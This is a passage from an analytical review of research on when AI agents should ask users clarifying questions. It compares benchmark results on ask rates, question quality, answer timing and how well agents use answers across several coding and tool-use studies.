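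Waiting can also make a question unnecessary. If the agent opens last quarter's folder and finds only the board's slides, it may become 99% sure of its guess. Asking about the report would then save about 2.4 minutes on average, less than the time lost to the interruption. An agent should often explore briefly, then ask before doing much work based on one interpretation. The HiL-Bench experiments found that some gaps appear only after exploration.

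### Finding outcome-critical gaps

To study these decisions, researchers need to know which gaps matter. Pu and colleagues at Scale AI built a procedure that removes information from complete tasks and then runs agents on the incomplete versions. They took tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and MCP-Atlas, in which agents answer requests by choosing and calling software tools.

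A language model first divides each request into pieces of information, such as a file name, a date range or an output format. It labels each piece as part of the goal, constraints, inputs or context, and rates it on two scales with the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Criticality is the damage a wrong value would do, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the right value. The procedure ranks the pieces by

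priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

This has the same form as *p* × *L*, with criticality as *L*, the loss from a wrong guess, and the other factor as *p*, the probability of guessing wrong.

The model then rewrites the request without one or two of the pieces. It can delete a piece or replace it with a vague phrase such as "the file" or a generic one such as "an appropriate format". Pu and colleagues used deletion for the published benchmark, although vague phrases did more harm in their tests. They suggest that an agent may notice when information is missing but will confidently interpret a vague phrase in its own way.

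The ratings are only a model's opinion, so agents then attempt each reduced task three times. Pu and colleagues call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway. They discard a fourth group, in which removing information produces a different but complete task. For example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a clear request to find all users.

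The procedure produced 233 candidates from 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany. In trial runs, 146 of these turned out to be outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final benchmark has 285 reduced versions across the three sources, 121 of them outcome-critical.

### How often agents ask and what they gain

Pu and colleagues ran five models on the reduced tasks, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows each model's pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts), the share of runs in which it asked a question, and the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions. Pu and colleagues did not report results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

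| Benchmark | Model | Without questions | With question tool | Ask rate | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 48% | 0.08 |
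| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 37% | 18% | 0.24 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 34% | 40% | 87% | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 79% | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 36% | 32% | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 81% | 0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 11% | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 73% | 12% | 0.06 |
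| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks when given complete instructions. Removing information lowered its score by 53 points, and access to the question tool restored 31 of them. The score with complete instructions was 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models, including Claude Opus 4.5, could solve with full information. They did this so that failures would be due to missing information rather than lack of skill.

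The ask rates come from agents that were told "this task may be missing critical information" and instructed to ask for any missing details. Without that prompt, they would probably have asked less. Pu and colleagues also don't report how often agents asked when the instructions were complete, so a high ask rate doesn't show good judgement. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of MCP-Atlas runs, although a fifth of the gaps there were benign.

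On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 11%. Part of the difference is reasonable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at guessing what is missing, which lowers *p*. On the tasks with outcome-critical gaps, it solved 45% without the tool, while GPT-5.2 solved none. But the tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by only three points, to 48%, and raised GPT-5.2's from zero to 71%, so the simulated user evidently had useful answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not request.

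Small gains in the table may be noise. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score for partial progress rose by seven points when it had the tool. That rise must come from chance or the added text in the prompt. Most of the gains on TheAgentCompany are no larger, and those tasks were hard enough that models often failed them even with complete instructions.

Gain per question shows how much of the user's time each improvement takes. MCP-Atlas has 100 reduced tasks, so one percentage point is one extra task solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but Claude asked about six questions for each extra task solved and GPT-5.2 asked about 14. If each question took the user five minutes, that would be 30 minutes per extra task for Claude and 70 for GPT-5.2. Either amount of time would be small for a task that takes a person half a day, but too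 much for one that takes ten minutes.

The measure can mislead when a model asks very little. The highest value in the table, for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, is based on a gain of about four tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a user who cared about the result would prefer GPT-5.2's 22-point gain to an agent that asked few questions and gained nothing. An average is also of little use in judging whether the agent should have asked one more question, which the ask-or-proceed rule is meant to decide.

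### Describing the user as busy

Another of Pu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring the value of an extra question. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the MCP-Atlas tasks with a note about the user in the prompt. In one version, they described the user as waiting in a live session to answer and told the agent not to guess. In another, the user was doing other work but was available. In the third, the user was a busy executive, and the agent was to interrupt only if proceeding would lead to a factual failure. Each version covered 300 runs, and gains are measured in the average score for partial progress, which was 39.3% without questions.

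| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting in a live session | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions added 0.13 points each. The 62 more that the agent asked when it had no note added 0.11 each, and the next 80, which brought the total to the level of the live session, added only 0.03 each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have asked many of its most useful questions first, so pressure to ask less mostly removed weaker ones, but it also reduced the gain by about a quarter. Given these figures, nobody with a normal workload should want the live session, though a user whose time is especially valuable might reasonably choose the executive setting.

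The agent also considered how much a gap mattered. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy. Pu and colleagues read this as good intuition about when clarification is necessary. But the notes told the agent how readily to ask as well as how busy the user was, so following instructions may explain much of the change between users. A note that described only the user's schedule would better test whether the model can judge by itself when a question is worth the interruption. Either way, adding a few sentences to the prompt more than doubled the number of questions the same model asked.

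Other changes to the prompt can make an agent ask unnecessary questions. Pu and colleagues tested an agent using GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany. With the standard prompt, the agent asked questions in 74% of runs with an outcome-critical gap and 58% of runs with a benign one. When they had it write an explicit plan first, it asked in 77% and 88% of runs, respectively. Planning seems to have raised more uncertainties without helping the agent judge which ones were worth asking about, although only 15 tasks had benign gaps.

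### When the answer arrives

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. They inserted a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", at a chosen point rather than letting agents ask. This separates the value of the information from the agent's skill in noticing that it needs the information.

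They used 84 of Pu and colleagues' reduced tasks and four models, one of which ran only on MCP-Atlas. For each model and task, they first measured how many actions the agent took with complete instructions. They then supplied the missing facts after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, and compared the results with runs in which the agent had the facts from the start or never received them. They ran each condition three times, for a total of 6,048 runs.

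Before the experiment, they set out a simple model. The commitment *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing fact. If those actions cannot be undone, the value of learning the fact at time *t* is limited by

value(*t*) ≤ value(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

The researchers expected clarification about goals to lose value fastest as the agent works, because the goal affects every later action. They expected clarification about inputs to lose value more slowly, since only some steps use a particular file or table, and the agent may find the right one by exploring.

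The next table gives pass@3 according to when the missing information arrived. A case is one model on one task.

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | Never | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
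| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, while agents that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. By the halfway point, about nine tenths of the benefit of learning the goal was gone. In the quarterly report calculation, a question still had half its value at the midpoint. If the value of learning a goal generally fell as quickly as it did on MCP-Atlas, the question worth 24 minutes at the start would be worth only two or three by then, and the agent should no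 longer ask it.

On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, learning the goal at 90% of the run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. Code is easy to rewrite, which may be why late information helped so much. A flaw in the timing also flattens these curves. Some of the software tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

In Gulati and colleagues' experiments on SWE-Bench Pro, clarification helped agents even late in a run. Success was 0.68 when a constraint arrived at 90% of the run and 0.56 when it never arrived, and the goal and input results also stayed above the baseline throughout. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none. Later in the paper, Gulati and colleagues accept that constraints kept some value at every point tested.

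The claim rests mainly on the MCP-Atlas results for input information, where the success rate was 0.25 when agents received the information 90% of the way through the task and 0.33 when they never received it. With 28 cases, that is a difference of two or three successes. For goals, the late figures are one percentage point below the baseline. The MCP-Atlas results for constraints neither support nor contradict the claim, because agents rarely succeeded even when they had the constraint from the start.

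Late information could still do harm in some tasks. Gulati and colleagues describe a task in which agents writing a budget report learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands. Those that rescaled finished tables sometimes introduced rounding errors. Agents should check such revisions, but the example doesn't show that users should withhold a rule they forgot to mention earlier.

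Even the steep curve for goals is based on only 18 cases, from four models working on a handful of tasks, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.39 is a drop from 14 successes to seven. The paper also lists 88 cases for SWE-Bench Pro, although running three models on 18 tasks would produce only 54. The researchers may have double-counted tasks with two kinds of missing information. On TheAgentCompany, agents solved at most 29% of tasks even with complete information, so timing made little visible difference.

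The runs were also short. Agents needed 6 to 20 actions for an MCP-Atlas task, so a message 10% of the way through arrived after the first or second action. The result shows that an agent should settle the goal before it starts, but it doesn't establish that an agent can safely wait three days to do so in a month-long project.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, giving agents a question tool to see when they would ask on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asked during the best period for clarifying goals. However, that period comes from MCP-Atlas, and the timing of goal information had no clear effect on TheAgentCompany.

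An agent's ask rate depends on the experimental setup as well as the model. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany, with the same hint about missing information, and recorded ask rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The models ranked in the same order in both studies, but the rates differed greatly between the studies. The two teams used different selections of tasks, and their harnesses may have differed too.

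Records of human projects also support asking early, but not only early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between clients and freelance programmers on Upwork, for jobs that paid at least $4,000. When clients revealed requirements missing from their first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. For this reason, and because a client may not stay available through a long project, the paper's benchmark allows questions only before coding starts. An agent in that position has to choose between asking now and never asking, which makes a question more valuable than it would be if the agent could ask later. But nearly a third of the requirements came out after the first quarter. Programmers might have learned some of these earlier by asking, while others may have occurred to the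 client only as the work progressed.

### How often deployed agents ask

Agents in everyday use ask much less often than agents in these experiments. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to log their work with coding agents on public projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. A turn runs from a user's message to the end of the agent's response. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after roughly 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

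Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. The ask-or-proceed rule makes the low ask rate look less alarming. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so a user who gets the wrong thing usually sees it almost immediately and can type a correction in about the time it takes to answer a question. Guessing is often better for such turns. The case for asking is much stronger in the rare long turns, such as the one in a thousand that lasted 55 minutes or more.

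The agent asked more often when it had more to do. It stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. The writing turns averaged 6.3 minutes and the others 3.5. This difference is in the direction the rule predicts, although longer turns also contain more choices to ask about.

Not every objection points to a question the agent should have asked, because Baumann and colleagues' category of corrections includes users who changed their minds. A language model assigned the labels, and in a test on 100 prompts it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time about whether the user was pushing back. The count of questions may be too low, because it appears to rely on Claude Code's dedicated question tool, which would leave out questions written at the end of an ordinary reply. The programmers were early adopters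 of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project.

Figures from Claude Code's developer, Anthropic, are higher. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examines how people use Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. The study compares how often Claude asked questions and how often people interrupted it across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to a caption that MarketNews reproduces. Both became more common as the user's goal became more complex, and questions increased faster. For the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's account of the results. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports that Claude Code paused to ask during complex tasks more often than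 people interrupted it.

Baumann and colleagues call their 3% figure surprisingly low compared with Anthropic's 16.4%. The figures conflict less than they appear to, because 16.4% applies only to the most complex goals, while 3% is an average over all user requests, including routine ones such as saving changes to a project. The users also differed, and the researchers may have counted questions differently. Showing whether Claude also asks more often than people interrupt it on hard tasks outside Anthropic's analysis would require sorting SWE-chat's turns by complexity.

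Many of these stops had reasons other than an unclear request. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* cites Anthropic's finding that 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% gathered diagnostic information, and 13% clarified a vague request. If the same shares held for the most complex goals, Claude would have asked about a vague request in only about 2% of turns. A choice between approaches can also depend on a preference the user never stated, and counting all of those choices would raise the figure to about 8%.

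## Asking useful questions and using the answers

An agent that asks a question can still deliver the wrong thing. The question may be poor, the user's answer may be incomplete, or the agent may fail to follow a good answer. For example, the head of finance might reply that she wants the board's slides and that they must not name customers, but slide five still names one. Researchers can't tell from the finished slides alone which step failed, so they also examine the questions, the replies and what the agent did with them.

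### Faults in the questions

Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for seven kinds of fault in 920 runs where agents had questioned the simulated user. The table gives the share of each model's runs that had each fault, except for asking at a bad time, which appeared in at most 4% of any model's runs.

| Model | Poorly formed question | Wrong target | Too many questions | Too few questions | Answer misread | Answer not used properly |
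|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% | 30% | 15% |

The high figures in the first column come mostly from compound questions, which bundle several requests into one message. The judging model counted these as a fault because a user may find it hard to answer every part. They seem to have done little harm in this experiment. GPT-5.2 asked poorly formed questions in 97% of all its runs and 98% of its failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 63% and 62%. This may be because Pu and colleagues instructed the simulated user on MCP-Atlas to answer whichever parts it could and to say that it wasn't sure about the rest. A busy person might answer the first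 part and overlook the others. But one message with three questions interrupts the user only once, so an agent shouldn't necessarily split it up.

Asking too little is much more closely associated with failure. Averaged over the five models, the judge found too few questions in 26% of all runs and 48% of failed runs, and questions about the wrong thing in about 40% of all runs and nearly 60% of failed runs. Because "all runs" includes the failed ones, these comparisons understate the difference between failed and successful runs. In the pooled published figures, agents asked too little in about 44% of failed runs and 15% of successful ones.

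This doesn't prove that more questions would have made the failed runs succeed. Two of the judge's three signs of under-asking apply only when a task lacks several critical pieces of information, and such tasks are harder anyway. The labels also come from a single language model. Still, GPT-5.2's results show why the number of questions is a poor guide to their usefulness. It asked too many questions more often than any other model, yet in 36% of its failures it asked too few about what mattered.

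The instructions for the judge include two questions about the same missing detail. An agent preparing a payroll needs an attendance file, and the folder holds one for April and one for May. The vague question is "What file?" A user who doesn't know which step the agent has reached might reply "the attendance file", and the agent still wouldn't know which of the two to use. The targeted question names both files and asks which to use. The user can answer it in a word, and can also see that the agent has found the right folder.

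When an agent offers a list of files, a hurried user may pick the April file because it is listed, even if the correct one is a revised version stored elsewhere. The judge therefore counted closed questions as a fault when the missing information needed a detailed reply. A closed question works for choosing between files, but not for finding out why two board members complained.

### Which answers help, and which users can give

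An agent can ask a clear question and still get information of little use. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied which information matters most in software repair. It derived six categories of missing information from expert reviewers' comments on 112 SWE-bench issues they had rated as badly underspecified. GPT-5 then rewrote complete issues with one to three of these categories removed, and an agent that could not ask questions attempted 700 of the rewritten issues. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the complete issues.

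Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model to predict success from the categories of information present in an issue. They then estimated the importance of each category by dividing up the model's predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the things that contributed to it. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of faults with neither the error message nor the software version, 35% with the message alone, 25% with the version alone, and 44% with both. The message adds 15 percentage points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, for an average of 17. The version adds 5 or 9, for an average of 7. The two averages add up to the full gain of 24 points.

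Information about the error, such as the message or the record of where the program crashed, accounted for 34% of the total importance. Implementation details, such as which functions to change, accounted for 18%, the software version and environment for 16%, the steps that reproduce the fault for 14%, a description of the expected behaviour for about 11%, and outside references for 7%. One plausible reason error information scored highest is that an error message often names a file and a line, so the agent has less code to search. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend, not an established ranking. The result also comes from a single agent fixing faults in code. A request for board slides has no error message, and describing what the user expects is most of the task.

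The researchers also conclude that people tend to leave out information other than what agents need most, but their figures conflict. The paper's table lists error information as missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour as missing from 33%, while the discussion swaps the two numbers. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, the category agents need most, which would contradict much of the conclusion.

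Users also have to be able to answer the questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 reduced issues. They counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the reduced one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy, observe or do, such as the crash record or the Python version. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which hidden components run, or for opinions, such as which version would be best. As the number of questions grew, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success levelled off.

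In a later test on 250 issues, only 37% of GPT-5's questions and 34% of GPT-5 nano's could be answered from the complete issue, which stood in for the user's knowledge. A real user could probably answer more, for example by running the program and reporting output that the issue left out. The researchers used these findings to design the rewards for training a small model to ask questions.

### How much of an answer reaches working software

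Even a complete set of answers doesn't guarantee a working program. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues measured both what agents learned by asking questions and how well their finished software worked. They wrote a full specification for each of 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, then reduced it to a short request of the kind a non-technical product manager might send. One example request is for a program that reads files, but it omits the full list of formats and how to handle malformed files. The agent has to build the whole project from scratch.

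The researchers put the details left out of the request into hidden records. Each record has a prepared answer and several phrases that should trigger it. When the agent asks a question, the simulated user matches it to the records and returns at most three prepared answers, or a stock reply if nothing matches. This prevents the simulated user from inventing requirements. A task has slightly more than 20 hidden details on average and the agent may ask 16 questions, so the agent can in principle recover them all. The researchers then test the finished program on inputs with known correct outputs, taken from the original project's tests or written to cover difficult cases.

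The table gives the results for six models in Claude Code.

| Model | Hidden requirements recovered | Questions matching no record | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 20.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 28.1% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.3% | 28.5% | 0.8% |

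Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every test. The first and last columns count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how many answers an agent wasted. One requirement may affect many tests, and a program can fail a test for reasons unrelated to anything the agent asked. MiniMax M2.5's score is weak evidence of how well it used answers, because it often failed to produce the required test script or a program that ran.

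A comparison on 50 of the smallest projects gives better evidence. Peng and colleagues added every hidden question and answer to the short request before the agent started, so it had nothing left to find out. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and both Claude models still did worse than with the original specification, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 did not. The researchers had used another model to check that the request, questions and answers together matched the specification, so the four models that did worse were probably affected by how the information was organised. An agent given a list of separate answers has to work out how they fit together, while a well-organised specification already shows this.

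Giving the agent examples to test its work against produced a larger improvement. GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of the tests in the usual setup and 61.8% when its workspace also contained example inputs and outputs that it could run. With the examples, it recovered slightly fewer requirements by asking (61%, compared with 64% without them). Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to being able to run the program and fix its errors, because the agent could have obtained the same examples from the user. But an agent that never requested the examples gained information from the files, and the measure of recovered requirements apparently doesn't count examples. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of having more information from the effect of being able to test.

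Allowing more questions had mixed effects. GLM-5.1 passed 23% of the tests with a limit of 8 questions, 37% with 16 and 34% with 24. Raising the limit from 8 to 24 increased the share of requirements it recovered from 58% to 71%, but more of its questions matched no record at the highest limit. The small drop in tests passed between 16 and 24 questions may be chance, but the higher limit brought no visible improvement.

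The harness affected how well agents used their answers, and all six models did worse in OpenHands than in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 recovered 73% of the requirements in Claude Code and 77% in OpenHands, but the share of tests it passed fell from 53% to 32%. The model and the records were the same, so the drop must have come from something in how OpenHands handled editing, running commands or keeping track of the work.

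The replies may also have been less complete than the figures for recovered requirements suggest. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced DeepSeek V3.2 as the simulated user, the share of requirements that GLM-5.1 recovered rose from 64% to 75%, but the share of tests it passed fell from 37% to 27%. The measure counts a requirement as recovered when the simulated user matches the requirement's record to a question. A weaker model in that role could match records too loosely or pass on their contents less clearly. A requirement could then count as recovered even if the agent had not received a clear answer.

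### One instruction in several messages

Work on chat assistants had already shown that models use information less well when it arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into pieces that together contained the same information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, and the assistant could reply in any way. Because the pieces arrived whether or not the assistant asked for them, the experiment mainly tests how well a model uses information rather than how well it asks for it.

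In one example, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains only 12, and the correct answer is five hours. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and mentions the melting in the last piece. An assistant that has already worked out three hours from the earlier pieces must then redo the calculation.

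The 15 models averaged about 90% when given the whole instruction and 65% when given it in pieces. Performance dropped even in conversations with only two user messages. Laban and Hayashi ran each task repeatedly and found that the models' best results fell slightly, while the gap between their best and worst results grew a great deal, so the same model could often solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in another.

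The researchers found that assistants wrote long replies, offered complete solutions too early, filled gaps with wrong assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. The researchers had not told the assistants that more information was coming, because users don't normally say so. They think the simulation is easier than real conversation, because every simulated user eventually supplies everything the assistant needs.

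Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that an early guess is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. The trouble starts because the simulated user never objects to a wrong guess. It simply reveals the next piece, which the assistant may take as approval of what it has done so far. On this account, the assistant can still solve the problem but has misunderstood which problem the user wants solved. The reply expresses this as a sum over the possible readings of a conversation:

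P(right result) = Σ P(right result given the reading) × P(the reading given the conversation)

If only one reading of a conversation can lead to the right result, a model that solves 90% of the tasks it understands but understands only 72% of the conversations will succeed about 65% of the time. The drop that Laban and Hayashi measured could therefore occur without any loss of problem-solving ability.

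Liu and colleagues go further, claiming that larger models or better training alone cannot close the gap because the user's messages leave out information that no model can recover. That doesn't fit the experiment they are explaining, in which the conversation contains the whole instruction by the end. The conversation still doesn't make clear how each new message relates to the assistant's last answer, but a model could learn to reconsider that answer whenever a new fact arrives.

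Their proposed remedy also suggests that the conversation already contains the information the assistant needs. They put a second model, a "mediator", between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete instruction, following guidelines that another model has drawn from pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task. They report that the problem also affects newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and that the mediator substantially reduces it. The assistant's abilities don't change, so the improvement must come from presenting the information differently. However, the guidelines come from the same simulated setting as the test, so they may partly reflect the simulated user's habits. A real user, for example, may stay silent about a wrong answer because they haven't noticed it.

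### Long coding sessions with a demanding user

Software agents face a harder version of the same problem because they may have written thousands of lines of code by the time a new requirement arrives. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 coding tasks from three existing benchmarks under two conditions. In the first, the agent received complete instructions and worked alone. In the second, a simulated developer made a brief request, reviewed the agent's plan, and then added or corrected requirements one at a time. The final code had to pass the same checks in both conditions.

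The researchers modelled the developer on the most common type of user in the SWE-chat sessions, an experienced programmer who writes short messages and insists on exact details. The simulated developer could search and read the agent's files. In one task, it asked for a way to carry several independent streams of data over a single connection. After broadly approving the plan, it specified what one function should return. It then corrected the configuration, the usage counters and the function for opening a stream, and finally asked for a missing method. One of the longest sessions had 27 developer messages and more than 1,000 agent steps.

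The table compares the two settings. The interactive scores combine two runs of each task, one with Claude Opus 4.7 as the developer and one with GPT-5.5. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Solved, complete instructions | Solved, interactive | Steps per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% (20.2–34.3%) | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% (18.5–32.1%) | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
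| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% (13.2–25.7%) | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% (12.1–24.2%) | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% (9.9–21.2%) | 86 → 144 | not available |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks in the interactive setting as with complete instructions, although they took more than three times as many steps. Sonnet 4.6 solved only about two fewer tasks out of 75, which could be chance, especially because the researchers ran the complete instructions only once. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat two runs on the same task as independent. The two models that led with complete instructions also led in the interactive setting, so interactive work and solving fully specified tasks are at least related abilities, although Raghavendra and colleagues describe them as separate.

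Most of the drop occurred even with a more forthcoming developer. The researchers tested a neutral developer that gave requirements when the agent asked, which took about four exchanges instead of seven. With Opus 4.7 playing the developer, GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% of the tasks when it had everything at the start, 29.3% with the neutral developer, and 25.3% with the demanding one. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7%, 29.3%, and 22.7%, respectively. Requirements that arrive one at a time seem to make the work harder, but some of the drop may come from the procedure, since interactive agents also had to save a plan and submit every revision for review.

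To see how much of the request the agents understood, the researchers used one model to break each task into 6 to 18 smaller goals and another to check the agent's plan and code against them. Some models' plans already covered more than 80% of the goals. The code from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually covered more than 90% on average, yet these models solved only 19% to 27% of the tasks.

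Part of that difference arises because 90% coverage of 14 equally weighted goals leaves more than one goal unmet, and a single unmet goal can be enough to fail the task. The checking model also judged whether the code appeared to address each goal, while the final tests checked whether it worked. Nearly all the successful solutions covered at least 90% of the goals, so learning what the user wants seems necessary for success but far from sufficient.

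The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. Roughly a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in code whose requirements the agent had understood. Another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent never implemented. About 14% were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions. In a further 12%, the simulated developer had never mentioned a necessary requirement, which Raghavendra and colleagues count as a flaw in their benchmark. Agents can also end the conversation early. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer could add anything else.

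Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures are rarely just failures to elicit information, and that agents struggle to keep their code correct as feedback accumulates. The labels support the first claim better than the second. The four causes above leave less than a tenth of the labels for regressions, in which a new requirement leads the agent to break working code. Technical mistakes are common, but they also occur when agents have complete instructions, and the researchers did not label the failures from those runs for comparison. Forgotten requirements are the clearest sign that the conversation itself causes harm, because an agent with complete instructions can check its work against a single list, while an agent that learns the requirements through conversation has to assemble that list from messages spread over hundreds of steps.

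## Inferring what the user wants without asking

An agent can sometimes work out an unstated requirement without asking the user. It can look at files, records and the conventions in existing code. An agent preparing quarterly slides, for example, could check last quarter's to see how to handle customer names. It can also follow common practice, such as putting all the figures in a table in the same currency. And if it prepared last quarter's slides itself, it may remember which version the head of finance rejected.

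The last source exists only if the harness keeps a memory between sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, lists five that keep no such memory. One is the widely used OpenHands, although it loads fixed instructions that people write for a project.

### When a lookup is better than a question

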